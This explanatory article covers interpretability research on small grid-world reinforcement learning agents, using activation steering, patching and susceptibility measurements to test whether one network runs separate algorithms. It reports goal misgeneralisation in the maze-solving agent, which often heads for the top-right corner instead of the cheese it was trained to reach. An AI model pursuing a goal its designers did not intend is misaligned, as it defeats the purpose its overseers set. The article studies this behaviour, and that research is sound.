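# Activation steering as a test of modular algorithms in neural network policies

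## What would it mean for one network to run several algorithms?

Activation steering changes what a neural network does without retraining it. While the network runs, an experimenter adds a chosen vector to the numbers that pass between its layers, and the later layers compute from the altered numbers. Researchers mostly use the technique to control language models, for example to shift the tone or topic of their text, but it can also help show how a network works internally. A trained agent may behave equally well in every situation yet use different internal machinery for some situations than for others. If so, some of that machinery might keep working under steering that disrupts the rest. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Agents with Susceptibilities*, turned this idea into a measurement on small agents that walk to a piece of cheese on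 a grid. Most of the direct evidence comes from that one preprint and that one environment, so the method is largely untested elsewhere.

### From observation to action

In reinforcement learning, an agent improves by trial and reward. Its policy is the function that turns its observation into probabilities over its possible actions. A neural network can compute that function, and Elliott and colleagues' agents are small enough to trace from input to output.

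The agent is a mouse on a 13 × 13 grid. The outer ring is wall, which leaves 11 × 11 open cells, and the mouse can step left, right, up or down. It observes three 13 × 13 arrays of numbers, which mark the walls, the mouse's cell and the cheese's cell respectively. Three convolutional blocks, which slide small filters across the grid, reduce these arrays to 128 numbers. Two more layers follow, each with 256 outputs, and a last layer produces a score, or logit, for each of the four moves.

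A layer's activation is the vector of numbers it outputs for a given input. Activations change with every observation, while the weights, the 197,444 adjustable numbers that determine how each layer transforms its input, stay fixed after training.

Suppose the mouse is five cells to the right of the cheese and the network's scores, or logits, are 4 for left, 1 for up, 0.5 for down and −2 for right. The softmax function raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives left a probability of about 92%. The logit margin is the chosen action's score minus another action's score. Here the margin is 3 over up and 6 over right, and a margin of 3 makes left about twenty times as probable as up. A steering intervention changes the top-scoring action only if it pushes one of these margins below zero.

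### The branching definition

A network that ran several algorithms would contain something like an if-statement. Elliott and colleagues write down the simplest case. Split the possible inputs X into two classes, X1 and X2, that do not overlap and together cover everything. Split the weights w into two groups, w1 and w2. The network then computes:

- F1 with the weights w1, when the input belongs to X1;
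- F2 with the weights w2, when the input belongs to X2.

X1 might contain all the states where the mouse is to the right of the cheese, and X2 all the others. Under this definition, changing w2 does not affect what the network does in X1.

F1 and F2 may compute the same function with different weights. "Several algorithms" can therefore mean that the network follows different procedures in different situations or, more weakly, that it holds separate copies of the same procedure.

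Ordinary training can produce separate copies of the same rule. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020) trained networks to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, modulo 100. They then froze the weights and searched for the subset that each sum needed. When they deleted the weights needed for the first sum from a feed-forward network, accuracy on that sum fell from 100% to about 20%, while accuracy on the other stayed at about 94%. In a recurrent network, the figures were 2% for the first sum and 100% for the other. Training had stored the rule twice, although one copy could have served both sums. The set-up favoured separation because each sum had its own input and output units, whereas the mouse uses the same set of input sheets and the same set of four scores in every situation. In a companion task where addition and multiplication shared their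 inputs and outputs, Csordás and colleagues found more shared weights in the first and last layers than in between.

Real networks do not branch as neatly as the definition requires, and Elliott and colleagues do not assume that theirs does. They propose an approximate version, in which the output depends on certain weights much more strongly for some classes of input than for others. A module is then a part of the network's computation that matters much more for one class of inputs than for others. The definition sets no threshold for "much more", so modularity is a matter of degree. The separation is also likely to be incomplete, because some part of the network has to distinguish X1 inputs from X2 inputs, and the weights that do this serve both classes.

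### Two agents that behave identically

An agent is in a corridor with a target to its left or right. Let d be the target's position minus the agent's, so d is positive when the target is on the right and negative when it is on the left. Here are two ways to make the agent always step towards the target.

- *One rule.* The score for right is d and the score for left is −d. The agent follows the sign of the displacement.
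- *Two rules.* The score for right is 2 × max(0, d) and the score for left is 2 × max(0, −d). One rule works only when the target is on the right, the other only when it is on the left.

With the target three cells to the right, the one-rule agent produces scores of 3 and −3, and the two-rule agent produces 6 and 0. Both choose right, with a margin of 6. The margins also agree for every other d, and softmax depends only on differences between scores, so the two agents assign the same probabilities to their actions. Even a complete record of moves and probabilities would not let an observer tell the agents apart, although only the two-rule agent satisfies the branching definition exactly.

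Trained networks can also produce the same behaviour through different mechanisms. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 small recurrent networks to report whether the number of ones in a binary sequence was odd or even. All 30 reached 100% accuracy. To find the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer, the team copied activations from a run on one sequence into a run on another and checked whether the output changed to match. The smallest set that succeeded more than 90% of the time had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen and four in one. This is evidence that networks with equal performance can be wired differently, though the number of units that carry an answer is not a count of algorithms. The team also built a recurrent network and a feed-forward chain whose outputs match exactly at a chosen delay. No number of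 trials on inputs and outputs can tell them apart, but recording one interior unit gives odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) describes a case closer to the corridor. It studies networks that take a pixel's coordinates and return its colour, so that each network draws a single image. One network draws a nearly symmetrical skull, and was bred by visitors to a website who repeatedly picked pictures they liked. The researchers trained a second network by standard gradient descent to copy the skull, and its image was effectively identical. They then varied individual weights in each network. In the bred network, the skull usually stayed symmetrical as it changed, which suggests that one mechanism produces both halves. In the trained copy, the symmetry almost always broke incoherently, and Kumar and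 colleagues conclude that separate pathways produce the two halves. The paper shows only a selection of these weight changes, though the researchers have published the full set. They also describe the pathways as entangled, so the copy is not a clean example of branching either.

Examining a network's internals may not identify a single algorithm. In the experiments in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, one circuit could be interpreted in several ways, and several candidate algorithms fitted the same network. Perturbing a network can rule out some explanations of its mechanism and still leave more than one possible.

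### Separate weights, separate activations and unequal strength

Saying that a network "handles left and right differently" can mean that it uses separate weights for the two sides, separate activations, or one mechanism that works more strongly on one side. Disturbing part of the network would have different effects in each case.

A third toy agent illustrates unequal strength. Its score for right is d + 0.5 and its score for left is −(d + 0.5). It steps toward a target one cell to the right with a margin of 3, but toward a target one cell to the left with a margin of only 1. It still makes the correct move for every target using a single rule, but that rule favors right. The table shows what happens when one number in each agent becomes zero.

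| Agent | Number set to zero | Target on the right | Target on the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule | multiplier of d | no preference | no preference |
| Two rules | right-hand multiplier | no preference | correct |
| Two rules | left-hand multiplier | correct | no preference |
| One lopsided rule | multiplier of d | correct | wrong |
| One lopsided rule | offset of 0.5 | correct | correct |

If left and right depend on separate weights, one deletion should impair the right and spare the left, and another should do the reverse. A failure on only one side is weaker evidence, because the lopsided agent produces it too. Without its multiplier, that agent always steps right, which is correct half the time, so an experimenter could mistake the multiplier for a "left module". If the multiplier is only reduced from 1 to 0.4, the agent errs when the target is one cell to the left but not when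 it is two cells to the left. So if a single mechanism handles both sides with unequal strength, a disturbance should affect both, and the weaker side should fail first.

A network can have separate activations without separate weights, and the reverse is also possible. A convolutional layer applies the same filter weights at every position, so in a maze-solving agent, cheese on the left and cheese on the right can excite different parts of the activation through the same weights. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent with a channel that is active wherever the cheese is. Silencing the left half of such a channel would disturb only the cases with cheese on the left, while altering the filter would disturb all of them.

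The reverse arrangement has separate weights and shared activations. Csordás and colleagues compare units to wires because two sets of weights can do different work and send their results through the same unit. Removing that unit harms performance in both classes of situation, while damaging one set of weights harms only one class. Steering acts on activations, so a difference in how two classes respond to it is not direct evidence that their weights are separate.

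Parts of a network can be wired separately without having separate functions. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) describes networks made of sparsely connected sub-networks, and finds that a moderately high degree of this separation can coexist with almost no functional specialisation. The definition of a module used here is based on what a part of the computation matters for, regardless of how the network is wired.

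### Steering, ablation and patching

Let h be the activation of one layer for the current input. Activation steering replaces it with

h' = h + s·v

where v is a vector of the same length as h and the number s sets how hard the experimenter pushes. The weights do not change. The layers after the intervention simply receive h' in place of h and compute the rest as usual.

The usual way to obtain v is to run the network on two inputs that differ in the feature of interest, record the same layer's activations in both runs, and subtract one from the other. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, did this with pairs of prompts such as "Love" and "Hate". The subtraction cancels much of what the two runs have in common and leaves a direction that roughly represents the contrast. The method needs no further training and works with a single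 pair. Adding a vector for weddings at the best layer of the language model GPT-2-XL raised the share of completions that mentioned weddings from about 2% to more than 90%. For the mouse on the grid, the contrasting input is the same scene with the cheese reflected to the mouse's other side.

For the one-rule agent in the corridor, we can treat d as the activation. If the target is three cells to the right, h = 3. Reflecting the target to the left would change the activation to −3, so v = −3 − 3 = −6. At s = 0.25, the steered activation is 1.5 and the agent still steps right. At s = 1, it is −3, the same as in the reflected scene, and the agent steps left. In a layer with hundreds of numbers, values of s between 0 and 1, or above 1, can yield activations that no real observation would produce, and the later layers' response to those is harder to interpret.

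Ablation and patching also change a network's internal activity while it runs. Ablation removes a part, typically by setting its output to zero, to test whether the behaviour needs that part. Patching substitutes activations from another run, as He and colleagues did with their parity networks, to test whether those activations carry the information that decides the output. When v is the difference between another run's activation and the current one, steering a whole layer at s = 1 is the same as patching it. Steering also lets an experimenter vary s, starting with a small value and increasing it step by step to find the point at which the agent changes its move.

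## What did steering first show about an agent with two goals?

The steering test on the open grid builds on a 2023 study of a mouse that often walked away from its reward. Mini and colleagues changed the activations of a maze-solving network, which another group had trained, while it ran. They could make the mouse ignore a piece of cheese or walk to a square they chose. They concluded that the network had more than one goal. Their experiments provide only indirect evidence about whether it also had more than one way of navigating.

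### A mouse trained to find cheese in one corner

Langosco and colleagues built the agent to study goal misgeneralisation, which occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. They trained networks numbered 1 to 15, and placed the cheese in network n's training mazes somewhere in the n × n squares at the top right. Mini and colleagues mainly studied network 5, which has 3.5 million parameters and 15 convolutional layers.

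The network receives a 64 × 64 colour image of the whole maze and moves the mouse in one of four directions or keeps it still. The mouse starts at the bottom left. The mazes range from 3 × 3 to 25 × 25 squares and have no loops, so only one direct route joins any two squares. The network trained on 100,000 mazes for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 each time the mouse reached the cheese. By the end of training, the mouse reached the cheese reliably.

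In these mazes, heading for the top right nearly always brought the mouse closer to the cheese, but it still had to find the right square within the 5 × 5 region. Network 1 didn't have to do this because its cheese was always in the same corner square. Turner, who supervised the 2023 study, found that network 1 never detoured to reach cheese placed elsewhere.

Network 5 was less consistent. When the cheese could be anywhere in the maze, the mouse went to the cheese in some mazes, to the top-right corner in others, and sometimes to neither. In one maze it came within three squares of the cheese but continued to the corner.

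### Which mazes led to the cheese?

To see whether this variation followed a pattern, Mini and colleagues ran the network on 10,000 random mazes. They kept the 5,239 that had cheese outside the old training region and a decision square, where the routes to the cheese and the corner split. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so always guessing "cheese" would be right that often.

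A logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of features into a probability, did better with three distances:

- the straight-line distance from the cheese to the top-right square;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese.

The three distances together predicted 82.4% of held-out cases correctly. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when any of them was shorter. The distance between the cheese and the corner mattered most. Leaving it out reduced accuracy to 75.9%, while leaving out either of the others lowered it by less than one percentage point. In one maze the mouse would make a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, but in another it would refuse a two-square detour for cheese farther from the corner.

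The number of steps to the cheese probably has a causal effect on whether the mouse goes for it. When the team lengthened the path and kept both straight-line distances the same, the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese. The evidence for an effect of the straight-line distance from the decision square is weaker. That distance correlates at 0.886 with the number of steps, and on a second batch of mazes it lost its predictive value in some regressions. Among networks 3 to 15, its coefficient was zero in three and had the opposite sign in one. If the effect is real, it is odd, because straight-line distance does not determine how soon a mouse in a maze can reach its reward, and an agent that simply maximised reward would use the number of steps instead.

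Mini and colleagues interpret the pattern as evidence that the network pursues different goals in different contexts. The regression shows that the mouse's choice depends on the maze, but it doesn't identify the mechanism. A single formula that weighed the cheese against the corner, and gave more weight to cheese close to both the mouse and the corner, could produce the same statistics.

### Subtracting the cheese

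The team's first and simplest intervention was to subtract the cheese vector from the network's activations at every step of the walk, which is steering with s = −1 in the notation h + s·v. The cheese vector is the activation with the cheese minus the activation without it, for the same maze and with the mouse at its starting square. It comes from a layer about halfway through the network and has 32,768 numbers, because the layer has 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that roughly maps the maze.

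At the starting square, the result of subtracting the cheese vector is trivial, because the subtraction restores exactly the activation of a maze without cheese. Once the mouse has moved, its activation is different, so the subtraction is no longer guaranteed to produce a sensible result. It still substantially lowered the probability of a step towards the cheese at the decision square in a test on 100 mazes. Adding random numbers of similar size to the same layer made the mouse's behaviour somewhat incoherent, so disruption alone does not explain the effect. Adding the cheese vector (s = +1) did not increase cheese-seeking.

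The team explained this asymmetry by supposing that the vector controls whether the network detects cheese at a particular place. Subtracting it would hide the cheese, while adding it would only signal cheese that the network had already detected. This account fits tests in other mazes, where a cheese vector taken from one maze usually worked only if the cheese lay within about two squares of its original position. In some mazes the mouse behaved exactly as if someone had removed the cheese, but in a few it did not, so "hiding the cheese" describes the effect only approximately.

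A reader of Mini and colleagues' original post pointed out that subtracting the cheese from the input image would trivially make the mouse behave as if there were none. Subtraction could have the same effect at any later layer that is still decoding the image, and should stop working only where planning has begun. On this view, the cheese vector changes what the network perceives, so its success is little evidence of how the network gets the mouse to the cheese.

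Turner also tried the method on networks other than network 5 and found that it worked on every one whose mouse ever went out of its way for cheese. The result for network 2 was ambiguous because its mouse rarely did so, and the result for network 14 was less clean.

### Eleven channels that track the cheese

One member of the team looked through the channels that the cheese vector affected and noticed that channel 55 had positive values where the cheese was and negative values elsewhere. The team picked out eleven such channels among the 128 by eye. Setting channel 55 to zero reliably weakened cheese-seeking, but only slightly.

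If the eleven channels carry only the location of the cheese, swapping their values between two mazes with cheese in the same place should not change the agent's behavior. Mini and colleagues tested this by resampling, a form of patching that replaces the channels' values with those from a run on another maze. Across 200 mazes, values from a maze with cheese in a different place changed the most probable action at the decision square 40% of the time, compared with 11% for values from a maze with cheese in the same place. The channels therefore affect the agent's behavior mostly, but not entirely, through the location of the cheese.

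A broader measure gave a less clear result. The team averaged the change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes and compared the eleven channels with eleven others chosen at random.

| Channels resampled | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| Eleven other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The cheese's location made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But these channels changed behaviour more than the others even when the cheese had not moved. The team may have selected channels with a large influence in general, and an average over the whole maze can hide a large change at one important fork. Even so, Turner thought the figures were somewhat weak evidence for the hypothesis that the channels depend only on cheese location.

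### Moving the target

Next the team wrote false locations into the channels. In channel 55, they set the activation at the grid point for a chosen square to +5.5, a value they had tuned by hand on a single maze. This changed one number out of 32,768, and the mouse often walked to the chosen part of the maze and ignored the real cheese.

To measure how well this worked, the researchers removed the cheese and targeted each square of each maze in turn. They scored each square by the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct moves along the direct path to it. For a path of two moves with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4, for example, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. In 13 × 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels, with a smaller value of +1.0 in each. The score is a per-move average, not the rate at which the mouse reaches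 the square. A mouse that made each correct move with probability 0.695 would complete a ten-step path without a wrong move less than 3% of the time.

Real cheese attracted the mouse more strongly than any of these edits did. Mini and colleagues infer that other, unidentified parts of the network also track the cheese.

The edits failed most often at squares far from the route between the starting square and the top-right corner. A member of the team guessed, without running the statistics, that in the largest mazes retargeting would succeed about 50% of the time for the top-left corner and 14% for the bottom-right. Resampling had the same limit, since the mouse usually went to the top right even when the inserted values came from a maze with cheese at the bottom right. The team's later measurements showed average scores falling as the mazes grew, contrary to their early impression that larger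 mazes were easier to retarget.

These failures resemble the mouse's normal behaviour, since it also tends to ignore real cheese far from the corner. The later layers seem to respond to an edited location much as they respond to real cheese, with the same preference for locations near the corner. The edits still raised a square's score at every distance from the corner route.

### The pull of the corner

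All of these interventions act on the cheese. Turner also wanted a vector for the corner, but his earlier attempts to find vectors for anything except cheese had failed. Then his teammate Peli Grietzer noticed that the mouse was more strongly drawn to the top right when the maze had a path into the extreme corner. To get the top-right vector, Turner opened such a path in an ordinary maze and subtracted the activations for the original maze from those for the modified one, again with the mouse at its starting square.

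Across 100 mazes, adding this vector raised the probability of moves towards the corner. Subtracting it did not lower that probability, and Turner could not explain why. A vector from one maze often worked in others, but imperfectly. In one large maze, a vector from a small maze sent the mouse to the centre instead of the corner.

Turner also varied the scale, s. In one maze, s = 0.5 had a minor effect and s = 1 drew the mouse strongly to the corner, while s = 5 and s = 10 added little. At s = 20, the mouse became much more likely to move down or left, away from the corner. A vector can evidently lose its original meaning when s is large enough. This can also happen with any method that increases s until the chosen action changes, as Elliott and colleagues' steering threshold does.

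The two vectors could take effect at the same time. When Turner added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same layer, the mouse ignored the cheese and headed for the corner. The evidence consists of example mazes, and Mini and colleagues claim only that the vectors sometimes don't interfere with each other.

### Two goals or two algorithms?

Mini and colleagues call the network's goals redundant, distributed and retargetable. The experiments support this for the cheese. Several channels carry its location, as do other parts of the network, and an experimenter can overwrite it. Some readers questioned the word "goal". One asked why channel 55 should count as part of a motivation to seek cheese when it might only encode a belief about where the cheese is. A member of the team replied that by "motivation" they meant the part of the computation that draws the mouse to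 wherever the cheese is, which includes the channel. The questioner accepted that motivation must reduce to simple operations, but doubted that editing beliefs would give reliable control over a smarter agent with complicated plans.

Under either description, the question about algorithms remains, because every successful intervention in the 2023 study fits two different designs. The network could have a single route-finder that accepts either the cheese or the corner as its destination, or it could have a complete route-finder for each. In both designs, a false cheese location sends the mouse to the wrong place. Hiding the cheese leaves the corner as the only destination, and strengthening the corner's pull sends the mouse there more often. Hiding the cheese while strengthening the corner's pull combines the two effects.

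Subtracting the cheese vector suppresses cheese-seeking and spares corner-seeking, but this doesn't distinguish the two designs, because it removes the destination and leaves the route-finding alone. An experimenter would have to damage the route-finding itself and see whether the mouse lost its way to the cheese but not to the corner.

The study does contain hints of a division within cheese-seeking. Edits to channel 88 had much the same effect as edits to channel 55, but edits to channel 42 worked only in certain parts of the maze. Tracing the network's output back to the activations behind it also suggested that later layers use channels 42 and 55 very differently. One team member interpreted the channels as gates that each start a cheese-seeking computation under slightly different conditions. Such computations would be close to modules. But the team had not worked out how the later layers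 use any of these channels, so this interpretation remains a conjecture.

The question is harder to settle in a maze, because moving the cheese also changes which walls the mouse must get around. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) uses an open grid of the same size as Elliott and colleagues'. An open grid of that size has only 14,520 possible arrangements of mouse and cheese, and an experimenter can move the cheese to the mouse's other side without introducing new obstacles.

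### What forecasters expected

The team approached the network with shard theory in mind. Shard theory is a hypothesis that training builds several goals into an agent, each most active in situations like those in which it earned reward before. After the first round of experiments, but before publishing any results, Turner (writing as TurnTrout) invited readers to predict them. In *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*, he asked how likely it was that the influences on the mouse's choices were "roughly disjoint" from its other capabilities, meaning that one could change where the mouse was trying to go without affecting its general ability to solve mazes.

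The answers ran from about 12% to 80%. The reader who answered 12% excluded edits to where the network perceives the cheese, because counting them would have made the test too easy to pass. Another reader, who answered 25%, expected the goals to be hard to disentangle from the maze representation in a convolutional network. The reader who answered 80% had been studying a similar agent and expected the mouse to fix on a single target and filter out a clear path to it. That reader also gave an 80% chance that the network plans over a single objective. These two answers are compatible because a general route-finder with a replaceable destination would make goals disjoint from maze-solving ability while using only one algorithm.

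In a question closer to the issue of separate algorithms, TurnTrout asked readers whether the team would conclude that the policy combined at least two sub-policies, one that roughly pursued the cheese and one that pursued the corner. Most readers who gave a probability put it between 60% and 85%. The results fit that description of the mouse's behaviour, but a sub-policy in this sense need not have its own navigation machinery.

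### An attempt to localise the corner-seeking

Another researcher later looked for where the corner-seeking arises in the same network by comparing two mazes that differed by a single wall. The wall determined whether the path to the cheese led up or right. In the last convolutional layer, the activations of channel 121 had a large sum when the path led up and a small sum otherwise. Channel 73 showed the same pattern when the path led right.

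These signals reliably indicated the way to the cheese when it was in the old training region, but often pointed to the corner when it was elsewhere. In one test, the researcher selected decision squares where channel 73 was high and the cheese lay outside the training region. The mouse went right in 98% of these mazes, but the cheese lay to the right in only 33%. The later layers apparently still responded to the channel as they had in training.

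The researcher then set channel 121 to zero in 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner. The mouse's success rate rose from 40% to 52%. This shows that the channel causes upward moves, but the test does not isolate the corner goal. A mouse seldom needs to go up to reach the bottom-right corner, so weakening any upward push would help it, whether or not the push came from the corner goal. These channels also did not hold all the relevant information. When the researcher zeroed sixteen important channels at once in an example maze, many of the mouse's moves changed, but it still went to the cheese.

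The direction channels are evidence against a complete separation of the two goals. Channel 121 indicates "up" when the cheese is up and, in many unfamiliar mazes, when the corner is up, so the network uses the same signal for both goals near its end. Earlier layers could still compute the two routes separately and send both results to the same channels.

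## How are candidate modules found before anything is steered?

A steering test on the open grid produces an average threshold for each of four directions. One of them will be the highest even if the differences are pure noise, so an experimenter who measured first and then called the most resistant direction a module would always find one. The experimenter therefore has to say in advance which situations are expected to have their own modules. Before steering any activations, Elliott and colleagues randomly disturb a trained network's weights, measure how the disturbance affects each starting position, and mark the directions that stand out.

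### The grid, the network and the training

Each of the 14,520 arrangements of mouse and cheese on the open grid is a possible starting state. A move into a wall leaves the mouse where it is. The episode ends when the mouse reaches the cheese or runs out of time. Reaching the cheese on step T earns a return of γ^(T−1), where the discount factor γ is 0.98 in most experiments. If the cheese is three steps away, the return is 0.96 when the mouse goes straight to it, 0.92 when it wastes two steps, and 0 when it never arrives.

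Each state's label gives the mouse's position relative to the cheese. Right, Left, Up and Down have 605 states each, and the other 12,100 states are diagonal, with 3,025 in each quadrant. In a Right state, the mouse is directly to the right of the cheese, so the correct move is left. In a Down-Right state, the mouse is below and to the right of the cheese, so up and left are both correct.

The network's weights fall into six components. The three convolutional blocks hold 9,728, 41,632 and 46,240 weights. The two layers after them, FF 1 and FF 2, hold 33,024 and 65,792, and the policy layer that produces the four scores holds 1,028.

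Elliott and colleagues train the network with REINFORCE, one of the simplest reinforcement learning methods. The mouse plays a batch of episodes with its current policy, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make each action more probable in proportion to the discounted reward that followed it. The main setting they vary is the mixing parameter α, the share of training episodes in which the cheese appears at a random cell instead of in the top-left corner. At α = 0, the mouse only sees cheese in the corner during training, and it learns to go there even when the cheese is later placed elsewhere. At α = 1, the cheese is equally likely to appear in any cell.

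### Three phases of training

At values in between, the policy improves in jumps. It stays almost constant for a long stretch and then changes quickly. With α = 0.6 and γ = 0.98, a typical run has three phases:

| Phase | What the mouse does | Mean local learning coefficient | Spread of susceptibilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | moves up or left with probability 0.5 each, whatever it sees | 28 | 0.0003 |
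| 2 | goes to the top-left corner, through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 | 0.003 |
| 3 | goes to the cheese by a shortest path | 329 | 0.012 at the start, 0.002 at the end |

The last two columns, which the next part explains, come from 25 and 10 training runs respectively.

Phase 2 already solves the Right, Down and Down-Right states. In all of them the cheese lies up or left of the mouse, or both, so a shortest path to the corner can pass through it. The mouse still needs to see a little, because directly below the cheese it must go up rather than left. In the other five groups of states, moving towards the corner brings the mouse no closer to the cheese in at least one direction, so it never gets there. Phase 3 must therefore add correct behaviour for those five groups and can leave the other three unchanged.

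The researchers assign a policy to a phase by measuring how far its action probabilities in all 14,520 states are from those of an ideal version of that phase. The cut-off is 15% of the largest possible distance. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* reports that every run with γ = 0.99 and α at 0.6 or 0.7 went straight from phase 1 to phase 3.

### From regret to a local learning coefficient

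Regret is the best achievable expected return minus the return the policy gets. G(w) is the regret of a network with weights w, averaged over starting states, and w\* denotes the weights at the end of training or at some checkpoint during it. A policy that always takes a shortest path has zero regret.

The next ingredient is a probability distribution over weights near w\*. Elliott and colleagues use

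p(w) ∝ exp(−1000·G(w) − 100·‖w − w\*‖²)

The first term favours networks with low regret, and the second keeps them close to the trained one. In Bayesian statistics, such a distribution is called a posterior, and the factor of 1000 (nβ) acts as the amount of evidence. The researchers sample from it with stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step moves the weights slightly towards lower regret, pulls them back towards w\* and adds random noise. Each chain runs for 6,000 steps, and each estimate uses five chains.

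The local learning coefficient, λ, measures how much regret these disturbed networks add:

λ ≈ nβ × (average of G over the samples − G(w\*))

If many settings of the weights around w\* give an equally good policy, the samples add little regret and λ is low. λ is higher when performance depends on more weights having nearly the right values, and in this sense it measures a network's effective complexity.

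The interpretation comes from singular learning theory, which studies Bayesian learning in models such as neural networks, where many settings of the weights can be equivalent. For a Bayesian learner that has seen n episodes, the theory gives each region of weights a score of roughly nG + λ log n, and the learner favours the region with the lowest score. Suppose one policy has 0.1 more regret than another but a λ lower by 100. The learner favours this simpler policy until n / log n reaches 1,000, at about 9,100 episodes, and then switches to the one with less regret. The trained networks follow the same order, with regret dropping and λ rising at each change of phase.

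A λ can also be estimated for a single component by varying its weights and freezing the rest. The results make sense for the early phases. The last layers account for most of the complexity in phase 1, when the mouse ignores what it sees, and the convolutional blocks, which process the image, account for most of it in phase 2.

### Making one starting state more common

A susceptibility estimates how a component's effective complexity would change if a particular starting state became slightly more common in training. Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) developed the method for language models in *Structural Inference*. There, the training text shifts instead, for example towards computer code or legal documents. Elliott and colleagues adapted the method to regret.

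Let G be the overall regret, G_s the regret on episodes that begin in state s, and D_s = G_s − G the difference between them. Redirecting a small share h of episodes to start in s changes the overall regret from G to G + h·D_s. This multiplies each nearby network's probability by about 1 − nβ·h·D_s, before rescaling, so networks become less probable if they do worse than usual from s and more probable if they do better.

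Now take a component C and let r be the rise in overall regret, G(w) − G(w\*), when only the weights of C move. The susceptibility is the change in the average of r per unit of h, divided by nβ. Working this out with the reweighting above gives a covariance:

χ_C(s) = −Cov(r, D_s)

The formula requires samples only from the original distribution, so it can be applied to each of the 14,520 states without retraining the network or drawing new samples.

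The estimate combines two sets of samples, one in which only C varies and one in which the whole network does:

χ_C(s) ≈ mean_C(r) × mean_all(D_s) − mean_C(r × D_s)

Suppose disturbing FF 2 alone raises the overall regret by 0.02 on average and affects every starting state equally, so D_s is zero in those samples and the second term disappears. If disturbing the whole network leaves a Right state with 0.2 less regret than the average state, its susceptibility is 0.02 × (−0.2) = −0.004. A Left state with 0.1 more regret than average has a susceptibility of +0.002.

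Elliott and colleagues take a negative value as a sign that more episodes from s would make the component simpler, and a positive value as a sign that more such episodes would make it more complex. When one group of states has clearly lower values than the rest, they suspect that a separate, simpler subroutine handles that group.

The formula allows two readings of a low value. The value can be low because the state's performance survives disturbances to the whole network, which fits a simple and robust subroutine. It can also be low because performance in that state drops more than in others when a change to C does damage, which means the state depends heavily on C. Baker and colleagues interpret negative values in language models in roughly this second way, as a sign that a component helps to predict the text in question. A low susceptibility is therefore evidence that the network treats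 a state differently, but the claim that the network treats that state more simply needs further support.

The technique has also recovered known structure in language models. Baker and colleagues used it in a 3-million-parameter model to separate the attention heads that continue repeated sequences from those that predict common short phrases. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) applied it to a 14-million-parameter model and found clusters for patterns such as the starts of sentences, mathematical notation and code-like syntax.

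### Two clusters at the start of phase 3

Each starting state has six susceptibilities, one per component, so it can be plotted as a point. In phases 1 and 2, the Right, Down and Down-Right states are spread out, while nearly all the others are close to zero. When phase 3 begins, the other five groups move to large positive values and form a second cluster, and the first three stay lower. The mouse now goes straight to the cheese from every direction, so its behaviour does not show this division.

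Elliott and colleagues' explanation is that the network runs a mixture of algorithms. The phase 2 policy was already optimal for Right, Down and Down-Right, so training could keep a simple subroutine for them and build a more complex one for everything else. This would be an approximate version of the branching described earlier.

The training distribution offers a competing explanation. At α = 0.6, all the episodes with cheese in the corner start from a Right, Down or Down-Right state. Including the random episodes that also start there, these states make up about 58% of all starts, compared with 29% under uniform placement. The sampling penalises overall regret, so it preserves performance in common states more than in rare ones. Even a perfectly symmetrical network could therefore appear to handle the common states more robustly. When Elliott and colleagues compute susceptibilities with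 uniformly placed cheese for a network trained at α < 1, the cluster no longer appears consistently.

The researchers also tested whether phase 2 leaves a lasting trace. With α = 0.5 and γ = 0.99, 79 of 104 networks passed through phase 2 and 25 skipped it. If the simple subroutine is a remnant of phase 2, networks that spent longer there should have a more distinct Down-Right cluster. At the end of training they did, with a rank correlation of −0.37 between time in phase 2 and the Down-Right susceptibility relative to the other diagonals. But those networks had also reached phase 3 later, and the clusters fade during phase 3. When the researchers compared the networks 6,000 updates after each had entered phase 3, the correlation shrank to −0.22, and the difference between networks that had visited phase 2 and those that had skipped it was no longer significant (p = 0.15). The data do not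 show whether the subroutine is real but quickly erased or the clusters are a passing effect of a recent change of policy.

Susceptibilities seem to pick out states that matter for learning. In phase 1, a few states outside the three favoured groups have unusually large values. In these roughly 20 states, either the cheese is one cell to the right of the corner and the mouse is on the left edge, or the cheese is one cell below the corner and the mouse is on the top edge. When Elliott and colleagues removed them from training, the share of runs that reached phase 3 fell from 91% to 67%. Removing the mirror-image states at the opposite corner had no significant effect (89%). The original states may matter simply because a mouse that heads for the corner ends up next to the cheese, where a single stray step earns a reward and teaches it to do more than go to the corner. The result supports using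 susceptibilities to find influential states, but provides little evidence about separate algorithms.

### Networks with no favoured direction in training

The α = 1 case avoids the problem of unequal training. The cheese is equally likely to be anywhere, every direction is as common as its mirror image, and the network goes directly to the optimal policy, skipping phase 2. If the susceptibilities only reflected the training distribution, the four cardinal directions should look alike.

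Elliott and colleagues trained 101 networks from different random seeds and examined them after 2,000 updates. In 79.2% of the networks, one or two cardinal directions had clearly lower susceptibilities than the diagonal states. Left and Up each stood out in about 30% of the networks, Right in 22% and Down in 20%. A single direction stood out in about 57% of the networks. Two stood out in 22%, and these were nearly always neighbours, such as Right and Down.

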